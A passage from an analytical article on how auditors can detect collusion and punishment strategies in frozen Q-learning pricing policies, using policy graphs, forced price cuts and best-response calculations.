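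With three firms, by contrast, over half the learned strategies simply charged the competitive price, and only 4 percent were win-stay lose-shift. Even among the 100 best strategies, 53 percent used longer punishments, and most of these followed a price path that occurred in no other run. An auditor who looked only for well-known strategies would miss them. Werner concludes that such strategies are highly specific to the rivals they were trained with.

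### What the Q-values add

Besides the price the policy prefers, each row shows what the algorithm estimated it would earn by charging other prices. In the high-high row of the table above, the entry for undercutting is 6.67, only 0.08 below the entry for staying high. Under grim trigger, the entry for undercutting would be 4.60, a gap of more than 2. This gap is the algorithm's estimate of how much it would lose by cutting its price, and the auditor can read it directly from the table.

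The lower entry for undercutting is not evidence of punishment, however, because the preferred price has the highest entry by definition. Undercutting will therefore look unprofitable in the table of any policy that prices high. It is more useful to check whether the entry is accurate, which the auditor can do by forcing the price cut in simulation.

Suppose two firms always price high, whatever happens. A firm that undercuts once and then returns to the high price earns 0.3679 + 0.95 × 6.75 = 6.78, slightly more than the 6.75 it earns by keeping its price high. If the high price still has the highest entry in the firm's table, and that entry is an accurate 6.75, then the entry for undercutting must be too low, and the algorithm has failed to learn that undercutting is more profitable.

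Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that Q-learning can get stuck in this way. In one of their results, every entry starts at zero and the firms at first choose prices partly at random. Both firms may happen to pick the same high price in every period of this experimentation. The entry for that price then becomes positive while the entry for undercutting is still zero, so neither firm tries a cut after experimentation ends. The same argument works for the competitive price. The proof uses only this sequence of events to give a lower bound on the probability, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

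Chica and colleagues also give conditions on the entries that an auditor can use to identify which kind of strategy a table contains. Some tables produce grim trigger or what they call an increasing-price strategy, both of which involve punishment. Others produce "naive collusion", which involves no punishment and is generally not an equilibrium.

In the standard model, most of the 20 or so random visits to each entry come early. A firm reaches a particular entry by chance only if both firms pick the right prices at random in one period and it picks the right price at random in the next. The chance of a visit is therefore proportional to the cube of the exploration probability. Seven eighths of the visits happen before the exploration probability drops to one half, about 173,000 periods into the run. An entry reached only by chance therefore mostly reflects profits against a rival that was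 still pricing at random at least half the time.

Entries near the settled prices are more reliable. Once a market has settled on constant prices, a single random choice is enough to test a price cut. A firm tries each possible cut about a thousand more times after exploration has fallen to 10 percent, by a rough calculation from the exploration formula. To test a cut followed by a particular price that its policy would not choose, the firm has to make two random choices in a row, which happens only a handful of times. The table is therefore a fairly good guide to what a cut earns if the firm then follows its own policy, but a poor guide to whether some other follow-up would earn more.

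### Fifteen prices

With 15 prices, the learned strategies no longer fall into a few named types, so Calvano and colleagues averaged them, but no typical strategy emerged. Because different runs settle on different prices, the average reaction function is almost flat, at fairly competitive prices. Averaging only across runs that settled on the same pair of prices gives a spike at that pair and lower prices elsewhere, but no other recognisable pattern. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso plotted the learned policies in their audit as grids and described them as "salt-and-pepper", whereas punishing policies that they wrote by hand form clean bands.

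Calvano and colleagues had more success with the graph, which shows how two policies trained together behave as a pair. In their example run, all 225 states lead to the settled prices, in 6 steps on average and 18 at most. Many of the paths pass through the same few states. From almost every starting state, both prices first drop towards the competitive level and then climb.

This run was fairly typical. In 92 percent of runs, play returned to the long-run prices from every state, and in 98 percent fewer than three states led elsewhere. Calvano and colleagues take the initial drop as a sign that the policies resume high prices only after a punishment phase, even when both firms have departed from those prices. The graph shows that high prices recover from nearly any disturbance, which a single forced cut cannot show. It is harder to tell whether the drop is a punishment, since it also follows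 disturbances in which neither firm undercut the other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso likewise found an average of 1.13 attractors per pair, and interpret this as a general tendency to return rather than as deterrence.

### Measuring the shape of the graph

Eschenbaum and Meylahn asked whether they could detect a reward-punishment scheme from the shape of the graph alone, without the prices. To learn what to look for, they began with a game small enough to have a known answer. It is the standard model with three prices: the Nash price (L), the monopoly price (H) and the midpoint between them (M). The game has nine states, and 101 pairs of strategies form an equilibrium at some discount factor.

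Their three main measures describe how play returns to the attractor, or to the one with the largest basin if the graph has several.

- **Maximum betweenness.** For each state outside the attractor, count the states whose path to the attractor passes through it, including the state itself. The maximum betweenness is the highest count.
- **Attractor in-degree.** Count the states whose arrow leads directly into the attractor, including the attractor's own arrow. If the attractor is a cycle, take the average over its states.
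- **Average path length.** Count the steps from each state in the basin to the attractor and take the average, with zero for the attractor itself.

Suppose both firms always charge L. All nine states then lead to (L, L) in one step, so (L, L) has an in-degree of 9, no path passes through an intermediate state, and the average path length is 8/9. Now suppose both firms use a three-price version of win-stay lose-shift. (H, H) leads to itself, (L, L) leads to (H, H), and the other seven states lead to (L, L). The attractor, (H, H), has an in-degree of only 2, and all eight other states return to it through (L, L). The average path length is (1 + 7 × 2)/9, or 1.67.

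The table also includes grim trigger and a pair that always charges H. Always charging H is not an equilibrium, but a failure to learn could produce it.

| | Always L | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger | Always H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractor with the largest basin | (L, L) | (H, H) | (L, L) | (H, H) |
| Profit gain at that attractor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum betweenness | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
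| Attractor in-degree | 9 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Average path length | 0.89 | 1.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Number of attractors | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Without price labels, the graph for "always H" is identical to the graph for "always L". That is acceptable in a test for punishment, since neither pair punishes, but the shape of the graph does not show whether prices are high.

The failure to detect grim trigger is more serious. Under grim trigger, (H, H) leads to itself and the other eight states lead to (L, L), so the largest basin looks competitive even though two firms that start at the monopoly price will keep charging it. Eschenbaum and Meylahn classify 28 of the 101 equilibria as competitive because play from most states ends at (L, L). Of these, 27 also have a high-price attractor with a smaller basin, protected by permanent punishment.

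Across the 101 equilibria, maximum betweenness correlates at +0.94 with the profit gain. It averages 1 in the "competitive" group, 5.3 in the 48 equilibria that settle at the middle price and 7.5 in the 25 that settle at the monopoly price. But only one equilibrium in the set has no collusive branch, so the correlation largely reflects whether punishment ends. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn instead took the measures from the attractor with the highest price, the correlation for maximum betweenness fell to +0.02.

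They then turned to learned policies. They trained 1,800 pairs with 15 prices at six discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. They varied the discount factor because no run at 0.95 ended in competitive profits, so using 0.95 alone would have left them no competitive runs for comparison. They also trained 600 pairs with five prices using Decentralized Q-learning, a variant that provably reaches an equilibrium in some games. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the profit gain.

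| Measure | 101 equilibria | All 1,800 runs | The 500 runs at δ = 0.95 | Decentralized Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | +0.94 | +0.67 | +0.73 | +0.66 |
| Attractor in-degree | −0.83 | −0.67 | −0.56 | −0.41 |
| Average path length | +0.87 | +0.57 | +0.24 | +0.55 |

Maximum betweenness is also correlated with profits among pairs trained in identical conditions at δ = 0.95, where differences in the discount factor cannot have caused both the high profits and the shape of the graph. Among the runs at δ = 0.95 with a profit gain above 0.8, the median pair had one state that lay on the return paths of 223 of the 224 states outside the attractor. Learned policies seem almost never to be grim triggers, so the blind spot may matter less in practice than among the 101 equilibria.

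Eschenbaum and Meylahn call this pattern a signature of reward and punishment, but they tested it against the profit gain, which can be high without any punishment. A bottleneck can also arise without punishment. If the settled prices can be reached from only one other state, that state lies on every return path, whatever its prices are. In the nine-state example, that state is (L, L), which plausibly serves as a punishment. With 15 prices and a gradual recovery, it could be a pair of prices just below the settled ones. The auditor has to restore the price labels to tell whether the bottleneck is a punishment.

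Bottlenecks can also remain when prices are no longer high. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired frozen policies from separate runs, the average profit gain fell from 0.65 to 0.14, but the typical graph still had one state that lay on the return paths of 89 of the 224 other states. Among these pairs, maximum betweenness was almost unrelated to profit.

They present the method as a screen to help an authority decide where to look more closely. It has no cutoff that applies across markets, and a bottleneck may come from an operational constraint or from an arbitrary response in a state the algorithm rarely met. They say the screen cannot "identify agreement, intent, or competitive harm". It is practical only for small policies. With 15 prices, two firms that remember one period have 225 states, but three firms that remember two periods have more than 11 million.

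### Putting the prices back

Zhou's *Beyond Price Traces* (2026) also examines the graph of frozen policies but keeps the price labels. As Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe it, Zhou classifies attractors by price level and basin size, and studies ways of removing the high-priced ones.

An anonymous technical disclosure, *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026), describes a similar procedure. It places each attractor's average price on a scale between the Nash and joint-profit-maximising prices. It then keeps the attractors above a threshold and weights each by the share of states that lead to it, producing a single risk score. An optional step compares the Q-values of the policy's own price and the best one-period reply.

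A score of this kind measures how firmly high prices are established, not whether firms punish deviations. In the nine-state game, two firms that always charge H would get the highest possible score because every state leads to the monopoly price. Grim trigger, which does punish, would get a low score because only one state in nine leads there. An auditor interested in both prices and punishment needs the labelled score and the shape of the graph, but could still miss a grim trigger without inspecting small basins.

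A companion disclosure, *Attractor Surgery for Post-Training Repair of Collusive Pricing Policies* (2026), uses the graph to change a policy. It adjusts two Q-values for each state on a high-priced cycle so that the best one-period reply has a higher value than the high price, and leaves all other entries unchanged. It then rebuilds the whole graph, since play may now end up at another high-priced attractor, and repeats the edit until no high-priced attractors remain.

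### Why a list of inputs is not enough

A regulator might hope to avoid this analysis by checking only what information a policy uses, because a policy that does not take the rival's prices as input cannot respond to a price cut. For the simple market of the 2020 experiment, Harrington proposed prohibiting exactly the policies that condition on a rival's past prices, though he did not recommend the rule for real markets.

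*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) tested this idea by training Q-learning algorithms that saw only their own last price. Courthoud used five prices, made the products much closer substitutes than in the standard model (μ = 0.05 instead of 0.25), and ran 100 simulations. Prices and profits were still closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one.

Courthoud then forced one firm to undercut. The rival kept its price unchanged because its policy could not detect the cut. On average, the firm that had undercut lowered its price further before returning to the high price. It earned more in the period of the forced cut, but its own further cut made it earn less in the periods after.

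Such a policy can survive training because of how Q-learning evaluates a price cut. The update adds the immediate profit to the value of the next state, which here is the firm's own low price. The preferred price in that state is even lower and earns little, so the cut looks unprofitable overall. The firm could do better by cutting and then choosing a different price, but it would have to explore twice in a row to discover this, and that becomes very rare late in training. When Courthoud retrained one firm's algorithm against its rival's fixed policy, the algorithm found a more profitable strategy.

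Courthoud notes that this behaviour meets Harrington's definition of collusion, because departing from the high price leads to a loss, but he leaves open whether it should count. The behaviour fails the requirement that punishment be credible, since the firm would gain by not punishing itself. An auditor might check whether a forced price cut is unprofitable and whether the Q-value for undercutting is accurate. The behaviour passes the first check and can pass the second, because the cut does lose money if the firm then follows its own policy.

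An auditor can see the difference in the rival's reaction function, which does not change with the other firm's price. The auditor can also repeat the simulation with the rival held at its old price to measure how much of the loss after a forced cut comes from the rival. Suppose a firm in the standard model cuts from 1.78 to 1.66 and then charges 1.58, while its rival responds with 1.54, as happened on average in the 2020 experiment. By the logit formula, the firm earns about 0.246 in the second period. If the rival had stayed at 1.78, the firm would have earned about 0.355, more than the 0.323 it earned before the cut, so the loss in that period comes from the rival's lower price.

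## Responses that look like punishment without being a punishment strategy

A rival's lower price can wipe out the gain from a price cut even if the two policies don't deter undercutting. This can happen even when each firm has only two prices. Den Boer and colleagues constructed a pair of strategies that produces the whole pattern of the 2020 experiment, although one of the firms could undercut the other forever without consequences.

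### A cut that fails for one firm and pays for the other

Firm 1 plays HHLH and firm 2 plays HLHH. (Den Boer and colleagues write these strategies as CCDC and CDCC, with C for the high price and D for the low one.) Both firms price high if both did so in the last period. If firm 1 alone prices low, firm 2 responds by pricing low for one period, and firm 1 stays low for that period too. If firm 2 alone prices low, firm 1 keeps its price high. The table shows a forced cut by each firm in turn.

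| Period | Prices when firm 1 cuts (firm 1, firm 2) | Firm 1's profit | Prices when firm 2 cuts (firm 1, firm 2) | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | high, high | 0.3375 | high, high | 0.3375 |
| 1 | low, high | 0.3679 | high, low | 0.3679 |
| 2 | low, low | 0.2229 | high, high | 0.3375 |
| 3 | high, high | 0.3375 | high, high | 0.3375 |

When firm 1 cuts its price, firm 2's price falls, then both prices recover, and firm 1 ends up worse off at any discount factor above 0.2653. Two firms playing win-stay lose-shift would produce exactly the same price path. But the two firms' actual policies are not an equilibrium, because firm 1 keeps its price high however often firm 2 undercuts it. Firm 2 could price low in every period and earn 9 percent more than it does at the high price, while firm 1's profit would fall by almost two thirds.

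An auditor would catch this by forcing the cut on each firm separately. With two prices and the standard discount factor, that test is sufficient. Working through the possible strategies shows that if each firm responds to the other's cut by pricing low, and both prices then recover, neither firm can do better than keeping its price high. This isn't guaranteed with 15 prices, because a firm can cut to many different prices and follow each cut with many different plans.

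Den Boer and colleagues also object that the 2020 results are mostly averages. They ask for a formal definition of a reward-punishment scheme, a count of the runs that satisfy it, and tests with lasting price cuts and rises.

### What an ordinary competitor would charge

How far an ordinary competitor lowers its price depends on how deep the rival's cut was, which gives the auditor a way to tell its response from a punishment. In the standard model, the most profitable price against a given rival price satisfies

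p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − q)

where q is the share of customers the firm sells to at that price. The second column of the table solves this equation for several cuts. The third gives the average response of firms that had settled at 1.78, calculated from the percentage changes in the online appendix of Calvano and colleagues.

| Deviator cuts to | Most profitable one-period reply | Average reply in the 2020 experiment | Difference |
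|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 1.45 | 1.54 | +0.09 |
| 1.51 | 1.49 | 1.54 | +0.05 |
| 1.58 | 1.52 | 1.54 | +0.02 |
| 1.62 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 1.66 | 1.55 | 1.54 | −0.01 |
| 1.74 | 1.59 | 1.54 | −0.05 |

The competitive reply varies by 0.13 over this range, while the average observed reply hardly varies. The two are equal when the price is cut to about 1.62. Researchers usually force almost exactly this cut, so the standard test can't distinguish a punishing firm from an ordinary competitor.

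Cuts at the two ends of the grid are more informative. After a cut to 1.43, the average rival charges clearly more than an ordinary competitor would, so its response is milder. After a cut to 1.74, it charges about one grid step less than an ordinary competitor would. A punishment should also lower the price, but this response barely reduces the rival's own profit. If the deviator stays at 1.74, the logit formula gives the rival 0.335 in that period instead of 0.338.

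The deviator actually moved to between 1.55 and 1.58 on average. A competitor that foresaw this would maximize its short-run profit by charging 1.51 or 1.52. The average reply of 1.54 was slightly higher than that, so nothing suggests that rivals gave up short-run profit to hurt the deviator.

So the average reply looks more like a fixed fallback price than a textbook competitive response or a costly punishment. But these are averages, and Calvano and colleagues describe the individual responses as varying "rather capriciously" with the distance from the settled prices.

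### The pattern pair by pair

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso provide the counts that den Boer and colleagues missed. They trained each of their 1,024 pairs for two million periods and calculated the results for every pair separately. Unlike the 2020 procedure, their training stopped after a fixed time, whether or not the policies had stopped changing, and restarted the market from random prices every 10,000 periods. To check whether these differences mattered, they trained five more pairs by the original procedure and repeated the whole audit. The results held up, though five pairs are too few to estimate frequencies.

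After a forced cut to the best one-period price, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. In 1,006 pairs, or 98.2 percent, both firms returned to exactly the price or cycle they had started from, after 4.7 periods on average. Nearly every pair shows the drop and recovery, which settles the objection about averages as far as the return is concerned.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso nevertheless conclude from five checks of the frozen policies that the pairs have no punishment mechanism. One check pairs the policies with scripted opponents, and most of the policies undercut the opponent even when it would punish them for it. The other four checks examine the response itself.

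### Price rises also start price wars

A firm that raises its price increases its rival's profit. If both firms charge 1.78 and one raises its price to the monopoly level of 1.925, its own profit falls from 0.323 to 0.260 under the logit formula and its rival's rises to 0.396, so a cartel would have no reason to deter this deviation.

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off aggressive price wars. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test by forcing one firm up to the monopoly price for one period. In 960 of their 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price from about 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then recovered as they do after an undercut.

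Calvano and colleagues partly showed this result in 2020. In their appendix, they plotted the average response of firms that had settled at 1.78 and noted that prices were low after deviations in either direction, though "less harsh in case of upwards deviations". In the newer results, rivals likewise lowered their prices, on average to about 1.47 after a cut and 1.51 after a rise, a difference of one grid step.

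A forced price rise tests the competitive explanation better than any cut in the table above. The most profitable one-period reply to a price of 1.925 is about 1.66, but the rivals charged 1.51. Short-sighted undercutting cannot explain a price that low, because if the higher price had lasted, a rival charging 1.51 would have earned 0.383, less than it would have earned by leaving its price at 1.78.

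It is less clear whether this counts against punishment. A trigger strategy prescribes a path and reacts to any departure from it, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that the departure may be upward. The 100 best algorithms in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* deter undercutting, and they would drop to a price of 1 if a rival raised its price from 4 to 5, just as they would if it cut to 3.

Algorithms can also learn to start price wars when no firm has deviated. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), two Q-learning algorithms chose how much to produce without seeing each other's output. The market price equals a demand level, either 290 or 310 at random, minus total output, and each algorithm sees only last period's price. If each firm is meant to produce 75, a price of 140 can mean that both did and demand was weak, or that demand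 was strong and the rival produced 95. The algorithms learned to start a price war whenever the price fell low enough, so both weak demand and cheating triggered price wars. They had to respond to both, because ignoring low prices in weak markets would have meant ignoring cheating too.

That defence doesn't apply to the standard model, where each policy receives the rival's exact price and could easily respond differently to a rise than to a cut. Responding to a rise is allowed there but serves no purpose, and according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Epivent and Lambin find nothing like it in what economists know of human cartels.

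Epivent and Lambin also find that some algorithms settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and penalise departures from them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso add that this happened when the range of available prices was mostly below the Nash price, and that the algorithms started price wars when a rival raised its price towards the Nash price. In theory, the threat of even lower prices can hold firms at a bad price as well as a good one, but no firm would want such an arrangement. The finding suggests that training leads algorithms to penalise departures from whatever prices they happen to settle on, so an auditor who finds a price war after a deviation still does not know why the prices are high.

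### Prices that would have returned anyway

A forced deviation only changes the state from which two frozen policies start, so if they have one attractor, they must return to it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced all 225 states for each pair and found that in 914 of the 1,024 pairs (89.3 percent), every state led to the same attractor. In these pairs, prices would have recovered after any disturbance.

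To see how much of this is due to training, they ran the same test on 1,024 pairs of tables filled with random values. These had 3.39 attractors on average, and prices returned to where they had been in 70.4 percent of trials, compared with 99.2 percent for trained pairs. The high figure for random tables is to be expected, because two states picked at random in a large random map lead to the same cycle about two thirds of the time. Recovery after one forced cut is therefore weak evidence of anything, since untrained policies also recover more often than not.

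Trained pairs return faster than random tables, in 5.1 periods instead of 14.1, and more often return to high prices. The price index was above 0.3 in 94 percent of their returns, compared with 68 percent for random tables. The 68 percent is not very surprising, since prices picked at random from this grid average 1.70, an index of 0.50.

Conjeaud and colleagues use a related comparison to detect punishment automatically. They record how trained and untrained algorithms respond to many price cuts, then compare the shapes of the price paths using a distance measure that tolerates differences in timing. They also sort the paths into clusters. By both methods, the punishment pattern became more common as the two firms changed their prices simultaneously more often. Such comparisons show that training produced the response, but not that the response serves to deter price cuts, since training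 could also produce a common habit with no deterrent role.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat the single attractor as their pivotal finding and say it explains why price rises and price cuts have the same effect. They argue that with one attractor, the paths after the two "cannot differ". But a single attractor only requires the paths to end at the same point. One path could go through several periods of low prices while the other returned directly.

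A forgiving punishment strategy should also lead to a single attractor. Win-stay lose-shift, for example, punishes but still returns to high prices from all four states of the two-price game.

### Irregular policies and hand-written ones

The audit also compares the learned policies with competitive behaviour across all rival prices. For each of the 2,048 policies, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso took the reaction function at the firm's settled price and computed its rank correlation with the most profitable one-period reply. This correlation is 1 if the two always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across policies.

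They read this as a sign that the policies lack the structure needed to threaten punishment. The low average is evidence against ordinary competition, since a short-sighted competitor would score close to 1. But it is weak evidence against punishment, because a firm that charges 1.78 after its rival does and 1.47 after any other price makes a very clear threat and would score only about 0.12. The wide range is more informative, since the scores would lie close together if all the policies had learned the same simple trigger.

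The remaining check is whether a table of this size could hold a punishment strategy at all. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such strategies by hand, with the same 225 states and 15 prices. The first charges the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold and otherwise cooperates. When a scripted rival undercut it for five periods and then stopped, it punished for exactly five periods. The second also uses its own last price to track whether it has begun to punish, and once it has, it never stops.

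This removes one excuse for the learned policies, but that excuse was already weak because a table with a separate entry for every state can represent any strategy with one period of memory. The two hand-written strategies are also poor models of what the 2020 experiment might have found, because neither would reproduce the drop and recovery when playing against a copy of itself. Two copies of the permanent punisher would stay at the Nash price after a single cut. Two copies of the other strategy would take turns undercutting each other indefinitely, as two tit-for-tat players do, because each would punish the other's last punishment.

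### The same checks on a strategy that does punish

The audit lacks a known punishment strategy that returns prices to their original level after a deviation, though one is easy to construct. Both firms charge 1.78 if last period both charged 1.78 or both charged 1.47, and they charge 1.47 in all other states. This is win-stay lose-shift with 15 prices available. A firm that undercuts gains about 0.03 in the first period and loses about 0.10 in the second, and prices return to 1.78 in the third. At the standard discount factor, neither firm can improve on the strategy in any state, so it is an equilibrium with a credible punishment.

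The table compares this strategy with the audit's results. The last column and the average correlation of zero for random tables both follow from the rule itself.

| Check | Trained pairs | Random tables | Win-stay lose-shift with 15 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices return after a forced deviation | 99.2% | 70.4% | always |
| Average periods until the return | 5.1 | 14.1 | 2 |
| Attractors per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 | 1 |
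| Share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Average rank correlation with the competitive reply | 0.18 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Rival cuts its price after a price rise | 94% of pairs | not reported | always |

The trained pairs are close to the real punisher on every measure. The punisher also returns to its usual prices from every starting point, barely follows the competitive reply, and responds to a price rise with the Nash price. These results therefore can't prove that a pair does not punish, because a pair that does punish produces similar results.

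Judging by the direction test, the trained policies didn't learn a slightly different strategy, which would charge 1.78 whenever both firms had charged at least 1.78 and otherwise follow the same rule. That strategy would deter undercutting equally well but ignore price rises, and it also has only one attractor. If the trained policies punish at all, they do so whether or not the rival's move did any harm.

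The trained policies also respond less regularly than the constructed punisher. The punisher's responses take only two values, while those of the trained policies are scattered across the grid and differ from pair to pair. Irregular responses can still make a price cut unprofitable, as they did in 92 percent of pairs. But a few of the scattered responses are likely to be mild, and a rival that knew where they were could exploit them.

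### Where the low prices come from

The attractor explains why prices come back, but not why they first go down. A rival with a random table would respond to a cut from 1.78 with a lower price only 60 percent of the time, and its average price would be 1.70. The trained rivals lowered their prices in 99 percent of pairs, to about 1.47. Something in training must have put low prices in so many of the surrounding states. The overshooting that Calvano and colleagues observed after small cuts also suggests this.

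Early learning may explain why the reply in the 2020 experiment varied so little with the size of the price cut. When both firms still price at random, the best price in every state is about 1.58, according to den Boer and colleagues, and the tables in the 2020 experiment initially favour that price in every state. A policy that had learned little more than this about a rarely visited state would set roughly the same price after a cut of any size, or after a rise. The average reply in the experiment was 1.54, one grid step away from 1.58.

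The explanation fits the replication less well, because 1.47 and 1.51 are two or three steps below 1.58. The algorithms in those pairs had evidently moved away from their starting values. They may have learned that a price near the Nash level does best in states where the two firms have not yet coordinated. Low prices would then be their normal response, and the settled high price would be the exception.

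Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, attributes both the high prices and the apparent punishment to the algorithms experimenting at the same time. Each algorithm forms its first estimates against a rival that is also experimenting, and the errors in those estimates persist after experimentation fades. On this account, the low prices after a deviation would be a by-product of learning and would not help keep prices high.

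The effect of the discount factor offers some evidence against the last step. *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021) trained algorithms in a market with identical products. When the algorithms explored at random, prices were competitive at low discount factors and rose only once future profit had enough weight. When they started with very high estimates for every price and tried another price only after the current one fell short of its estimate, prices were high even at a discount factor close to 0. Punishment cannot matter to a firm that ignores the future, so the second group's high prices must come from poor learning. The first group's results are what we would expect if the threat of low prices sustains high ones. However, the discount factor also affects how fast an algorithm learns, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the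 threat.

It may not matter much whether the low prices began as a leftover. If a firm's policy returns it to low prices whenever coordination breaks down, a rival that cuts once and then follows its own policy loses money, just as it would against a strategy designed to punish. An accidental response can also be credible and so meet Harrington's definition of collusion. But it also has to deter a rival that doesn't go back to its old policy after one cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan against each rival with its policy held fixed, and it earned 17.5 percent more on average than keeping to the settled prices.

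## Testing the frozen policy against better strategies and new rivals

The 17.5 percent gain conflicts with the 2020 experiment, in which the algorithms seemed to give up almost nothing. The two results are easier to compare if we know how an auditor finds the best plan against a frozen policy and why a forced price cut can fail to reveal that plan.

### Solving for the best plan

A frozen rival does not adapt, so the firm facing it has an ordinary planning problem. In each of the 225 states s, the rival charges a known price, r(s). If the firm charges p, it earns a known profit, and the next state is the pair (p, r(s)). Let V(s) be the highest discounted profit the firm can earn from state s onwards. Then

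V(s) = the maximum over p of [ π(p, r(s)) + δ × V(p, r(s)) ]

This resembles the Q-learning update, but the auditor already knows every profit and every next state and so doesn't need to explore. The auditor starts with V at zero everywhere, calculates the right-hand side for all 225 states, uses the results as the new V and repeats. Each round removes at least 5 percent of the remaining error, so almost none is left after 300 rounds.

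The auditor also needs the value of the firm's own policy, which satisfies the same equation without the maximum because the policy fixes the price in every state. The difference between the two values is the forfeited payoff. If it is zero for both firms at the settled prices, the pair is in Nash equilibrium on path. If it is zero for both firms in all 225 states, the pair is also subgame perfect, so each firm does best by following its policy even after a deviation.

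In theory, this test separates punishment from a failure to learn. Chica and colleagues prove that grim trigger is subgame perfect if the firms give enough weight to future profit. Naive collusion, which involves no punishment, is not a Nash equilibrium unless the price is an equilibrium of the one-period game.

### What a one-period cut can miss

Following a price cut with a different plan can be much more profitable than returning to the old policy, as a constructed example shows.

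Suppose a firm and its rival both charge 1.78. After a deviation, both charge 1.54 for one period and then return to 1.78. But the rival's policy also has two odd entries, which make it charge 1.93 if the firm charged 1.66 last period and the rival charged either 1.54 or 1.93. The table compares a one-period cut to 1.66 with a permanent one.

| Period | Prices after a one-period cut (firm, rival) | Firm's profit | Prices if the firm stays at 1.66 (firm, rival) | Firm's profit |
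|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.66, 1.78 | 0.352 | 1.66, 1.78 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 1.54, 1.54 | 0.250 | 1.66, 1.54 | 0.230 |
| 3 and later | 1.78, 1.78 | 0.323 | 1.66, 1.93 | 0.414 |

The one-period cut lowers the firm's discounted profit by 0.04, and no other one-period cut from 1.78 raises it. Keeping the price at 1.66 raises discounted profit by 1.57, or 24 percent. An auditor who forced every possible one-period cut, but no longer ones, would conclude that the rival's response deters cutting.

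The two tests are related by a simple formula. For each period of a plan, let g be what the firm would gain by making that period's price change and then returning to its own policy. The gain from the whole plan is

total gain = Σ δ^(t−1) × g in period t

In the example, g is −0.040 in the first period, −0.018 in the second and +0.090 in every later period. The profitable changes all occur in states that neither undisturbed play nor a single forced cut would reach. Each change is worth about 1.4 percent of the firm's discounted profit, but the gains add up because the firm can repeat the changes every period.

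By the one-shot deviation principle, if no one-period change is profitable in any of the 225 states, no plan of changes can be profitable either. The check has to cover every state, because checking only the settled prices rules out much less.

### 0.2 percent or 17.5 percent

Calvano and colleagues call the lost payoff the Q-loss. The table compares their results for the main experiment with those of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso.

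| | 2020 experiment, 1,000 runs | 2026 audit, 1,024 pairs | 2026 audit, five pairs trained to the original stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms at a best response from the settled prices | 50.5% of runs | 1 pair | not reported |
| Average forfeited payoff from the settled prices | 0.2% | 17.5% | 10.4% |
| Average forfeited payoff over all states | 1.8% | not reported | not reported |

In the 2020 experiment, about two thirds of the runs with constant prices were in equilibrium, compared with 29 percent of those with two-period cycles and under 3 percent of those with longer cycles. Many of the other runs missed equilibrium only because an algorithm had settled one grid step above or below its best price. Subgame perfection was very rare. Across all 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the average Q-loss never exceeded 1.2 percent. Calvano and colleagues conclude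 that even a very smart opponent could gain little by exploiting the trained algorithms.

In the audit, only 124 of the 2,048 policies were a best response to their partner. The median gain from the best plan was 16.2 percent, close to the mean, so the result did not come from a few extreme pairs. The firm with the largest gain, 93.7 percent, must have been earning about the Nash profit or less, because the logit formula limits a firm's profit on this price grid to about 0.43 per period.

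Many of the best plans probably do more than undercut. The most profitable one-period cut earned an average of 0.035 extra, about 11 percent of a typical period's profit. A firm could expect roughly that gain every period if its rival never responded. To gain 17.5 percent against rivals that do respond, some plans presumably lead the rival to charge more than its settled price, as in the constructed example.

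Differences in training explain at most part of the gap. The gain was 17.5 percent in the audit's main pairs, which trained for a fixed two million periods with regular restarts, and 10.4 percent in the five pairs trained by the original procedure. Five pairs are a small sample, but the standard deviation of the Q-loss in the 2020 experiment was only 0.4 percentage points, so five pairs from the same population would be very unlikely to average 10.4 percent. Either the two studies measured different things or one of the calculations is wrong.

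Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that their figure and the 2020 Q-loss measure different things. As they read the 2020 procedure, the Q-loss is the gain from a single price change on path, after which the firm returns to its own policy, whereas their figure is the gain from the best complete plan.

The numbers fit this explanation. By the formula above, a plan gains 17.5 percent if its one-period changes are worth about 0.9 percent each on average, with later periods weighted less. The average Q-loss over all states is 1.8 percent, twice that amount. So a plan that leaves the settled prices could gain a lot even though the Q-loss at those prices is 0.2 percent.

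The 2020 paper is ambiguous about how best responses were calculated. Calvano and colleagues write that they hold the rival's strategy fixed, solve "a system of linear equations" for the true Q-values, and then determine each algorithm's best response. But the equation contains a maximum over the firm's next price, so it is not linear. It becomes linear if the firm's own later prices are also fixed, which would give exactly the one-step calculation described in the 2026 paper. By the one-shot deviation principle, that calculation would correctly identify subgame perfection when applied in all states, but when applied only on path, it could wrongly count a pair of strategies as a Nash equilibrium.

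The rest of the passage suggests instead that the calculation covered complete plans. It refers to optimal strategies and best responses to the rival's strategy, and the remark about smart opponents makes sense only if complete plans were covered. The description could be shorthand for a standard method of finding the best plan, which solves a series of linear systems and improves the policy after each one.

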